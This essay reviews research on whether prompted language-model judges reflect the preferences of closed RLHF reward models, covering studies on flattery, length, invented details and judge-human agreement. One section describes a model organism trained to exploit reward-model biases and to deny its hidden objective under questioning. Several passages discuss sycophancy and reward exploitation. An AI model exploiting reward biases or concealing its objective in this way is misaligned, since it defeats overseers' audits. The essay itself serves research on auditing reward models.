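Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared what models favour when they write with what they favour when they judge. In one task, to measure preferences in writing, they asked each model for five summaries of a Reddit post that would earn grades from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-graded ones as preferred. To measure preferences in judging, they showed the model two existing summaries and asked which was better.

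They then calculated a score for how strongly each of ten features was associated with a summary being preferred. A score of 1 means that the preferred summary always had more of the feature, and −1 means that it always had less. These are some of the scores for people and for GPT-4o.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the post's intent | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
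| Matches the post's formality | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Words not in the post | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o's scores as a judge put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten features in the same order as people's scores did ($\tau = 0.82$), but its writing matched people's order on only 26 ($\tau = 0.16$). Gemini 1.5 Flash's writing came closest to people's order, with a $\tau$ of only 0.29.

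The set-up probably exaggerates the difference, because a model that has to produce five summaries of increasing quality may make each one longer than the last. Oh and colleagues checked that the summaries with a grade of 5 were the most similar to the models' ordinary output. This is reassuring about the top grade, but it doesn't show that the lower grades reflect anything the model would normally avoid. Still, the preference for new words changes direction between the two tasks, and a researcher who looked only at GPT-4o's judgements would not have predicted that.

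This complicates the inheritance assumption, because RLHF directly trains a model's writing. If OpenAI's reward model strongly favoured length, that preference should appear first in GPT-4o's writing, and GPT-4o's verdicts could badly understate it. The reward model might equally have had a mild preference for length that training amplified. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include OpenAI's reward model.

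Oh and colleagues had access to the reward models for two open chat models from the Tülu 2.5 family. Both chat models have 13 billion parameters, but one was trained with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and the other with a 70-billion-parameter one. On the summarisation task, each reward model's ranking of the features was closer to people's than its chat model's was, whether the chat model was writing summaries or judging them. So the chat models had not picked up, or had lost, some of the reward models' preferences.

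The two chat models were poor judges, picking the summary that people preferred only 52% of the time. Their scores for individual features were also low. The score for matching the post's intent, for example, was 0.10 for one model and 0.19 for the other, compared with 0.60 for people. Current frontier models judge far better, so this result may have little relevance to them.

The appendix also gives scores for a third Tülu model, which was trained with DPO and so had no separate reward model. All three judges rank the features almost identically, and any two of them disagree on at most 3 of the 45 pairs. If reward models strongly influenced the chat models' judgements, I would have expected the DPO model to differ more from the other two. The most likely explanation for the agreement is that the models have the same origins and learned from similar preference data. The reward models may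 also have had similar preferences, in which case the comparison couldn't have revealed much inheritance even if it occurred.

### Preferences from before RLHF

Christian, Kirk and colleagues' 2025 study of one-word answers found only uncertain evidence that reward models built on the same language model share preferences. The 2026 follow-up is more convincing because it includes controlled training runs.

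Christian and colleagues first tested ten leading open reward models on 54 prompts, half about the best things and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (success, freedom, ability) and *communion* (love, family, friendship). On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on negative prompts. They found the same difference in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma themselves, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

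They then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both the others. A pair of reward models from other developers had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its biases.

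These experiments use single words and mostly small models, so they can't show how much of a reward model's preference between two full answers comes from pretraining. But they show that a shared preference doesn't prove the chat model got it from the reward model through RLHF. If Claude and its reward model both favour communion words, both may have got this from the pretrained model they were built on.

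A researcher who only wants to predict the reward model's choices can use any resemblance between the judge and the reward model, whatever its cause. But the researcher would need to know that the two share a base model, which companies rarely disclose. And the resemblance wouldn't show what the developer chose to reward, which is often the reason for studying reward models.

Another possible source is supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages and measured the positions they took on 550 questions about contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels in 92% of the cases they checked.

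Fine-tuning often changed the models' positions quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chat model, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, usually changed positions less. With PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but the rise on climate change seems too large for that description.

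The researchers explain this by noting that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take similar positions, so comparing them gives little information about which position to favour. When they built a dataset where the positions differed, preference training could change the models' values substantially. A reward model is unlikely to pass on a preference that was absent from its training data, so if a judge favours neutral answers about immigration, that preference may well come from the fine-tuning examples, some of which another company's model may have written.

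The experiment measured what models write, so it leaves open whether their judgements changed by the same amount.

### Knowing a reward model's tastes without sharing them

A judge that has learned a lot about its reward model may still not apply that knowledge when asked which answer is better. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so. They describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog.

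The researchers trained Llama 3.3 on synthetic documents describing about fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate even where chocolate is inappropriate. They then used DPO to make the model act on these biases. A classifier counted the biases exploited in each response, and the responses with the highest counts became the preferred examples.

The model exploited the biases more, including five that the researchers had kept out of the DPO data. It had only read about these five, and training on the others was enough to make it act on them. This is some of the better evidence for inheritance, because it shows that preference training can affect behaviour well beyond the examples it covers.

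But it also shows why the model's preferences are hard to infer from its behaviour. At this stage, when a user asked why it ended answers with documentary recommendations, the model attributed the habit to a bias in reward models and added that such biases don't reflect what people prefer. So it wrote in a way it believed reward models would score highly, and described that way of writing as a fault. Shown two soup recipes, it could have judged the one without chocolate better and still predicted that a reward model would score the other higher.

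Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test the model as a judge, so we don't know which recipe it would have picked. The reward was also a classifier's count of known biases, which is much simpler than a real reward model. A final stage of training taught the model to deny its objective, and its confession rate under automated questioning fell to nearly zero. A model's own account of what its developer rewarded therefore can't safely replace a test.

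The inheritance assumption ignores the wording of the judging prompt, which matters because the same model could give different verdicts when asked "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer would your reward model prefer?" The second question seems closer to what the researcher wants to know, but the chat model has probably read published research on reward models in general and may base its answer on that. The researcher would then learn nothing about the developer's own reward model.

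### Whether broad tendencies are enough

Defenders of the method can accept most of this. They only need the judge to share the closed reward model's broad tendencies, such as favouring longer or more cautious answers, even if it doesn't match the reward model on every pair. A researcher who runs thousands of counterfactual pairs can detect such a tendency even when the individual verdicts are noisy.

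This is a reasonable reply to Chen and colleagues. Their results concern individual pairs of answers, which often differ in many ways, and the starting model's much larger preferences could hide a weak but consistent effect of training. If the aim is only to learn whether a reward model favours length, it doesn't matter much whether the judge gets any particular pair right.

The results from Oh and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they concern broad tendencies. GPT-4o favoured length both when writing and when judging, but much less strongly when judging. For new words, the direction of its preference differed between the two. The reward model's preference may have matched GPT-4o's judgements rather than its writing. In that case, RLHF either made GPT-4o write in a way its reward model scored poorly or failed to stop it, which makes it harder to argue that RLHF would reliably have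 shaped its judgements.

A match on broad tendencies would also be weak evidence of inheritance, because these tendencies are the most likely to have several causes. If people somewhat prefer longer answers, a reward model will learn this from their comparisons, and a good judge may predict it from what it has read about people's preferences. The two would then agree about length without either having influenced the other. A match on an unusual preference that people don't share would be much better evidence, but a defence based on broad tendencies offers the least support for claims about such preferences.

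So I think the reply justifies using a judge to suggest hypotheses about a closed reward model's broad preferences, but not treating the strength of the judge's preference as an estimate of the reward model's.

### A test with checkpoints

Researchers can directly test whether RLHF passes on the reward model's preferences by giving the same judging prompts to a chat model's checkpoints from before and after RLHF, then comparing both sets of verdicts with the choices of the reward model used in training. If it does, the later checkpoint should agree with the reward model more often than the earlier one. The earlier checkpoint is essential because it shows how much agreement already came from pretraining and fine-tuning.

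Agreement with the reward model could also increase because RLHF makes the chat model better at following the judging instructions, which would raise its agreement with any decent reward model. To check for this, researchers could train two chat models from the same checkpoint against different reward models, then test them on response pairs where the reward models disagree.

Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, and the original checkpoint agrees with reward model A on 500 of them. After training, the chat model trained against A agrees with A on 560, and the one trained against B on 450. This 11-percentage-point difference is well beyond sampling error, and a general improvement in judging can't explain it, because both chat models had the same opportunity to improve. If both had agreed with A on 530 pairs, there would be no sign that training had passed on the reward models' preferences.

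The researchers could also calculate the implicit reward, since they would have both checkpoints. If the implicit reward matches the reward model but the chat model's verdicts don't, the chat model learned to apply the preferences when writing but not when judging. If the implicit reward also differs from the reward model, training didn't instil the preferences properly, which would explain the chat model's poor agreement as a judge.

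Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did something close to the first half of this. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, which made eight training pipelines. The PPO runs used the open reward model ArmoRM. They tested checkpoints throughout preference training on short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks a friend what it was like. They gave the model the friend's true opinion in stars and asked which of eight remarks the friend would make. The remarks were descriptions of the cake and their negations, such as "not amazing".

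From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either. They describe the third-person version of the task as simulating an LLM-as-a-judge. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training, so training on ordinary answers did affect a rather different, multiple-choice task, which gives some support for inheritance. However, the starting model seemed to matter more than the preference dataset or the training method, which fits Christian and colleagues' results.

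Predicting what a tactful friend would say is different from judging which of two answers is better, because a model could predict a white lie accurately and still rate it poorly. The experiment could test whether the checkpoints inherit ArmoRM's preferences if they judged pairs of remarks and ArmoRM scored the same remarks. Murthy and colleagues already have PPO runs from two starting models, so they could check whether both move towards ArmoRM's choices, and use the DPO runs to see how far a model moves without training on ArmoRM's scores.

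The Tülu models are also a good place to start, because Oh and colleagues have already compared the chat models with the reward models used to train them. Their comparison lacks the checkpoint from before RLHF and a direct measure of how often each judge chooses the same summary as its reward model. A positive result would make inheritance more credible for GPT, Claude and Gemini, but wouldn't establish how strong it is in those models, since their developers use longer and more complicated training. Those developers have the checkpoints and reward models, so they could run the test and publish the agreement rates without releasing either.

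## How closely prompted judges match actual reward models

OpenAI has compared a prompted judge with some of its reward models, although the comparison didn't test inheritance. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for a rubric that would make a language model choose the same answers as a reward model. After the search, the judge agreed with one of the reward models on about 76% of held-out pairs. This is rare direct evidence about closed reward models, but an outsider couldn't have produced it because the search used the reward model's scores.

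Other researchers have had to work with open reward models, where prompted judges agree with the reward model more often on ordinary pairs of answers. However, the two can strongly favor opposite answers when the choice depends on a single feature.

### Fitting a rubric to a closed reward model

OpenAI's method is called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed throughout, and only its rubric changes. For each prompt $x$ and pair of answers, the reward model's scores give a probability that the first answer is better, and the judge gives one too. ARGO looks for the rubric that brings the two probabilities closest together on average:

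$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x, y_1, y_2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right].$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The penalty for that pair, which is averaged with the penalties for the other pairs, is 0.09 if the judge gives the answer 60% and 0.33 if it gives 40%. If the reward model is at 52% and the judge at 48%, they pick different answers but the penalty is only 0.003. The agreement rate counts this as a full disagreement, so a rubric can match the reward model's probabilities well and still have a mediocre agreement rate if many pairs are close.

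The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model, the policy, writes candidate rubrics. Each one usually has a set of criteria, a description of each criterion and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs. The rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the policy more likely to write rubrics that score well.
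4. A review of the latest attempts goes into the policy's next prompt, with notes on what worked and what didn't.

Sodhi and colleagues tested this on two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users (Population A), and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). Agreement on held-out pairs rose during training for both. For Population A, it reached about 76% when the rubrics were trained on the reward model's labels and about 64% when trained on the users' original choices. The researchers attribute this difference to the reward model smoothing out noise in those choices, which leaves a clearer pattern for the rubric to capture.

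It isn't entirely clear what the 64% measures. In its main results, the post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If that definition applies here, a judge tuned on real users' choices matched the reward model on 64% of pairs. But the researchers may have checked each kind of rubric against its own kind of label. The 64% would then be agreement with individual users, and the noise in their choices would limit how high it could go. Only under the first reading does the figure show how well the judge can stand in for the reward model.

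### The missing figure for an untuned judge

A researcher outside OpenAI who asks GPT which of two answers is better has no labels from OpenAI's reward model, and so can't build the judge that reached 76%. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often the same judge would have agreed with the reward model if simply asked to pick the better answer, so we can't tell whether the search added two points or twenty.

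The rubrics trained on users' choices are a somewhat better guide, because outsiders can collect human votes. But those choices came from the same population whose preferences the reward model had learned, and votes from other people on other prompts would probably be less useful. An untuned judge wouldn't necessarily score below 64%, because fitting a rubric to noisy choices could make a capable judge worse.

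ARGO shows that agreement depends a good deal on how the rubric is worded. For Population B, agreement rose sharply twice, at roughly steps 200 and 600 of training. The early rubrics relied on overrides, such as a rule that capped the overall score at 3 for an answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to weigh the criteria itself. The judge model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the rubrics. An outsider who writes one prompt by hand can't tell whether it resembles the early or the late rubrics.

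A different judge, or a rubric that adapted to the prompt, might do better than the 76%. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues think can be too coarse when the material is varied.

### What the fitted rubrics contained

The rubrics for the two populations were quite different. One of the best rubrics for Population A ranked relevance and concrete output, such as code, lists and names, above accuracy, and described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to this rubric, the reward model seemed to favour answers that accept the user's premise and confirm their view in a confident tone, and to penalise answers that are too cautious or refuse to guess.

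The rubric for Population B rewarded responses that gave exactly what the user had requested, with few extras and no menu of options. It gave more weight to factual accuracy and following instructions precisely. It penalised claims to have done something the model couldn't do, such as sending an email. Refusals rated higher if they were under 60 words and contained little apology.

Sodhi and colleagues describe the first reward model as mildly sycophantic. They warn that training a chat model hard on these signals could make it more flattering, a risk they compare to the sycophancy problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o. They also note that the two populations saw different prompts and answers, so differences between the rubrics can't be attributed to taste alone.

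The search also selects rubrics for their overall agreement with the reward model, so a useless criterion can survive if it does no harm. Population B's rubric includes continuity with the user's earlier preferences, for example, but nobody tested whether the reward model's scores change when only that feature changes. Population A's judge disagreed with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, so its rubric may be wrong in places. The rubrics are best treated as well-informed hypotheses about what OpenAI's reward models favour.

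The two populations complicate using GPT as a stand-in for "OpenAI's reward model", because a judge that matches the reward model for general users could be wrong about the one for experts. OpenAI had also trained at least one other reward model, on people's comparisons of web pages. In one example, it preferred a better-looking page whose buttons were broken. The post doesn't link any of these reward models to a particular version of GPT, so an outsider wouldn't know which one a given chat model should resemble.

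### Untuned judges on ordinary answers

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give figures comparing judges without a tuned rubric to open reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a study of how chat models learn to exploit weak reward models. They needed a stronger reference to measure this exploitation, so they averaged the scores of two open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. They then used prompted judges to check the reference.

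On 444 pairs, two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family chose the answer with the higher average score 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. The two Skywork reward models agreed with each other on 91.4%. They share a developer, so it is impressive that a judge with no access to their labels came within about six points of that rate. This is probably the best evidence that a prompted judge can predict a reward model's ordinary choices.

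Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the reference on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but its choice often depended on the order of the answers, which left the pair undecided. This happened on 24% of the pairs in one set of 294. Counting each undecided pair as half an agreement lowers its agreement rate to about 79%.

The answers in this study came from small chat models of differing quality, which probably made many of the comparisons easy. ARGO used different pairs, a different judge and reward models with different training data. Because of these differences, the figures don't establish that judges resemble open reward models more than closed ones.

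### Pairs that differ in one feature

An agreement rate on ordinary pairs doesn't show whether a judge and a reward model favour the same features. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with counterfactual pairs, using the four open reward models, three proprietary judges and human voters described earlier. The five features they chose were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

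To make a pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The pair consists of the two rewrites because a language model tends to change other things when it rewrites a text. If the researchers had compared the original answer with the first rewrite, they could have mistaken the effect of those changes for the effect of the feature.

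The questions for length, formatting and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. Testing flattery requires questions that express an opinion, so the researchers generated 100 of them, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The instruction for adding flattery was to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top. The experiment therefore tests fairly mild agreement. A more agreeable answer may also concede more of the user's claim, so the two versions may differ in content as well as tone.

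For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model picks the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of the human voters. The two measures are then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the model picks the version with more of the feature, and $b$ the share in which only people do. The model's skew minus people's skew is $a - b$, while the miscalibration rate is $a + b$. The miscalibration rate is therefore at least as large as the gap in skew, but it can be high even when the skews are equal, because $a$ and $b$ can both be large.

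The table gives the average skew of the open reward models and the skew of the human majority. The last column shows how much the three voters agreed, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3.

| Feature | Open reward models | People | Agreement among voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 90% | about the same | 81% |
| Length | 60% | 34% | 72% |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | 77% |
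| Vagueness | 61% | much lower | 86% |
| Flattery | a little below people | about 50% | 74% |

The reward models matched people well on list formatting, where their choices differed from the majority's on only 13% of pairs. They did badly on jargon, where they differed on more than 50% of pairs. If a reward model and people had these skews but were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on 49%. The average disagreement across all five features was 39%.

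The vagueness figures are less trustworthy than their high agreement suggests. Because the questions were about research on language processing, the researchers did the voting themselves instead of recruiting people online. They already regarded vagueness as a flaw, and the vague answers were probably easy to recognise.

The voters hardly agreed on length and flattery. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on this measure, or slightly less if some voted for a tie. The human majority on any one of these pairs is therefore close to arbitrary. The reward models' 41% miscalibration rate on flattery is hard to interpret as a result, since even a perfect model of people's average tastes could have scored badly. The skews are more reliable because they average over about 100 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of around ten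 points.

### Flattery

The prompted judges picked the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. People picked it about half the time, and the open reward models picked it slightly less often than people. The difference between the judges and people is well outside the margin of error.

A researcher who used GPT-4o as a stand-in for these four reward models would have reported that they favour flattery in about 80% of pairs, when the true figure was 50% or a little lower. Rates of 80% and 50% also mean that the judge and the reward models chose different answers on at least 30% of the pairs.

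This doesn't count against the inheritance assumption, because GPT-4o wasn't trained against these open reward models and there is no reason to expect a match. The judges' preference for flattery could still have come from the closed reward models behind GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. The experiment can't rule this out, and OpenAI's description of the reward model for general users as mildly sycophantic gives it a little support. But Sodhi and colleagues didn't measure how often that reward model picks the flattering version of a counterfactual pair, which might be 55% of the time or 85%.

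The result is more damaging for researchers who use judges as a substitute for people. Judged against GPT-4o, the open reward models would seem to undervalue flattery by about 30 points, but the human votes show that the fault was mostly in the judge. (GPT-4o had also written the answers, which complicates its own verdicts.)

Open reward models differ a lot from one another, so a general difference between them and prompted judges may not explain the gap. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on school maths problems. They measured how often each scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, first with correct solutions of about 170 words and then with padded versions of about 480 words. An older reward model from OpenAssistant did much better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored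 a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. A judge that mildly favours longer answers would get the direction of the length preference right for the OpenAssistant model but wrong for the newer ones. But all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. OpenAI's reward model for general users may share this preference, if the rubric is right that it penalises caution.

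### A search designed to find disagreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, whereas Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the choice in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. (A different Wang led *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.) They studied the eight-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and is one of the two reward models in Wang, Du and colleagues' reference. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because it was a cheaper substitute for human judgement, not as a stand-in for Anthropic's reward model.

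The search starts with a language model that reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models then add each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The program keeps the features that best combine a high reward with a low judge win rate, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats the process.

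In the strangest result, putting three spaces between words raised the average reward on questions asking for a political opinion by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. The search found this feature by accident, after one of the original answers contained a typo. The effect was larger for questions about conspiracy theories, but for workplace emails the extra spaces lowered the reward by 3.7 points.

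Invented details are a more worrying case. The researchers asked about events that never happened and compared answers with and without specific false details. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the answers that contained them only 16% of the time.

Some of the other results depend more on Claude being right. When users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Claude preferred those answers in only 17–26% of pairs. Readers might disagree about whether the suggestion is patronising or considerate. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy removed features that they didn't think people would dislike and printed sample pairs for readers to check, but they collected no human votes. They expect the choice of judge to matter little as long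 as the judge is capable, which is easy to believe for triple spacing but much less certain for the mental health suggestion.

These results don't show how often Claude and the reward model disagree, because the search selected for disagreement. The program tried about 320 features for each of 20 topics and discarded those that the judge favored or the reward model did not favor. Seventeen features, from seven of the topics, reached the final test, and ten of these had statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even if the two models had agreed on 99% of all features, the search would still have selected for the remaining 1%. Testing on new prompts helped exclude flukes, but it didn't make the surviving features representative.

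The search shows that a judge and a leading open reward model can have strongly opposed preferences that ordinary comparisons would miss. None of the ordinary answers the researchers sampled contained triple spacing, and fewer than 2% of the answers about invented events contained a made-up quotation from an official. A chat model trained against this reward model might never learn to use triple spacing, because the chat model would have to produce some before the reward model could reinforce it.

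### How an agreement rate of 84% can hide a reversal

This helps to explain how prompted judges can agree with Skywork reward models on about 85% of ordinary pairs while one of them rejects features that such a reward model favours. Suppose a judge and a reward model compare 1,000 pairs. On 900 ordinary pairs, they agree 90% of the time. The other 100 pairs turn on flattery, and there they agree only 30% of the time. The overall agreement rate is

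$$\frac{0.9 \times 900 + 0.3 \times 100}{1000} = \frac{810 + 30}{1000} = 84\%.$$

Suppose the reward model picks the flattering version in 85 of the 100 flattery pairs, and the judge picks it in only 15, all of them among those 85. They agree on those 15 pairs and on the 15 where both pick the plain version, which gives the 30%. A researcher who used this judge as a stand-in would conclude that the reward model penalises flattery, when the model strongly favours it. The overall agreement rate of 84% doesn't reveal this error, and it would have been even higher, at 88.8%, if only 20 of the 1,000 pairs had tested flattery.

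The numbers are made up, but similar things happen with real open reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra examples in which the answer with a given feature was the worse one. The fine-tuning lowered the skew for jargon by 26 points and for vagueness by 30 points, but barely changed the average score on RewardBench. A benchmark of ordinary comparisons could hardly distinguish the models before and after, despite their very different preferences on these features.

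Wang, Du and colleagues trained two small reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, on comparisons from the same pool. They matched the two for accuracy, so that each picked the answer with the higher reference score in 79.8% of held-out pairs. They then used each one to train chat models and asked them about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels. The chat models trained against the Qwen-based reward model made up details in 97–100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama-based one did so in only 17–30%, but they had also learned to avoid answering, and left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% for the first group.

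Two reward models can agree with the same reference equally often and still produce nearly opposite habits in the chat models trained with them. An 80% agreement rate between a prompted judge and a closed reward model would not by itself show whether the reward model encourages a chat model to make up answers or to avoid giving them.

The same problem applies to the 76% that ARGO achieved on OpenAI's reward model for general users. Sodhi and colleagues report it as an average, without breaking it down by feature. The judge might have matched the reward model well on relevance and badly on flattery, even with a rubric fitted to the reward model's own labels.

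## How well prompted judges agree with people

Developers fit reward models to human choices, so a prompted judge that predicts those choices well should also predict the reward model's outputs. If so, a judge's agreement with people is evidence that it can serve as a stand-in, and outsiders can measure that agreement without access to the reward model.

The argument works only if agreement is very high or the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the same answer as people on a share $a$ of pairs and the reward model does so on a share $b$, with ties excluded. If $a$ and $b$ add up to at least 1, the two can agree with each other on any share of pairs between

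$$a + b - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - b|.$$

If a prompted judge and a closed reward model each match people on 95% of pairs, they must agree with each other on at least 90%. If each matches people on only 68%, their agreement with each other could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Published rates of agreement between prompted judges and people range from barely above chance to nearly 100%, depending on the answers being compared, the labels and how ties are treated.

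### The 80% figure

The best-known result comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. About 3,000 of the human votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. The other 3,000 came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions.

The table gives the agreement rates. The MT-Bench rates are for the first-turn questions. The "ties kept" column also counts a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers.

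| Who is compared | Ties kept (chance 33%) | Ties excluded (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% |

The agreement rate of more than 80% covers only pairs where both the person and the judge named a winner. On Arena, that was 63% of the pairs for GPT-4, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude. With ties excluded, the three judges agree with people at almost the same rate, but GPT-4 named a winner more often.

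The exclusions matter for stand-ins because researchers often test them on counterfactual pairs, where a judge is especially likely to change its verdict when the order is swapped. An agreement rate that excludes such verdicts is a poor guide to how well the judge will do on these pairs.

Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the answers. It was about 70% when they were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early open model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and even a mediocre judge can tell the answers of those two apart.

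When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's written judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes were probably careless, but people may also have given up sound choices because GPT-4's judgement was fluent. The 34% figure would be easier to interpret if some of them had read an equally fluent case for the answer they had already chosen.

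### The human ceiling

GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with one another (81%). This can happen because individual votes are noisy. A judge that always picks the more popular answer disagrees only with people in the minority, while two people can disagree whenever either of them is in the minority.

For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer. Two random people agree with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. A judge that picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $p_i$, which is at least as high. Let $h$ be the average agreement rate between two people, and let $c$ be the average of $p_i$, which is the highest rate any judge could achieve. Then

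$$h \le c \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling $c$ equals $h$ if people are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest. It reaches its upper limit if every pair divides people in the same proportion. For MT-Bench, $h$ is 81%, so the ceiling is between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% is close to the best possible. On a more divisive task where two people agree only 60% of the time, no judge could agree with people more than 72% of the time, and a judge that scored 65% might be excellent.

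The 85% and 81% figures aren't quite comparable, because the 85% leaves out pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, and people weren't tested for this. But the rates are also similar when ties are included. On the second-turn questions, people agreed with each other 67% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time. So GPT-4 probably predicted these voters' choices about as well as another voter would have.

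The argument for stand-ins works when a judge and a reward model both reach the ceiling for the same people. Both then pick the more popular answer every time, so they agree on every pair that doesn't split people evenly, even if the ceiling is only 68%. The argument fails when either one is well below the ceiling, or when the reward model learned from different people.

### Why GPT-4o matched only two thirds of Arena votes

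A year later, a stronger judge agreed with people much less often. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people on answers from 20 popular models. GPT-4o picked the voter's choice 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. Combining several judges raised the rate only to 68.6%.

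Much of the difference from 2023 comes from the answers being judged. Frick and colleagues chose models that did well on Arena and favoured those already trained with some form of RLHF, because they expected such models to be harder to tell apart. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 was also only about 70% for the most closely matched models, so the two studies are more consistent than they look from their headline figures.

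The exclusions differed as well. Frick and colleagues left out pairs that the voter had called a tie, but they didn't restrict the test to pairs on which the judge was consistent. Suppose a judge is consistent on two thirds of pairs and agrees with the voter on 87% of those, but does no better than chance on the rest. Its agreement rate across all pairs is only 75%.

Each Arena question has one vote, from the visitor who asked it, so we can't calculate how often two people would agree on these pairs. In 2024, we therefore couldn't rule out that GPT-4o's 68% agreement with the votes was close to the ceiling. In 2025, a reward model matched almost 80% of the votes, so the ceiling is well above 68%. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, 68% agreement would mean that GPT-4o picked the more popular answer only about 80% of the time.

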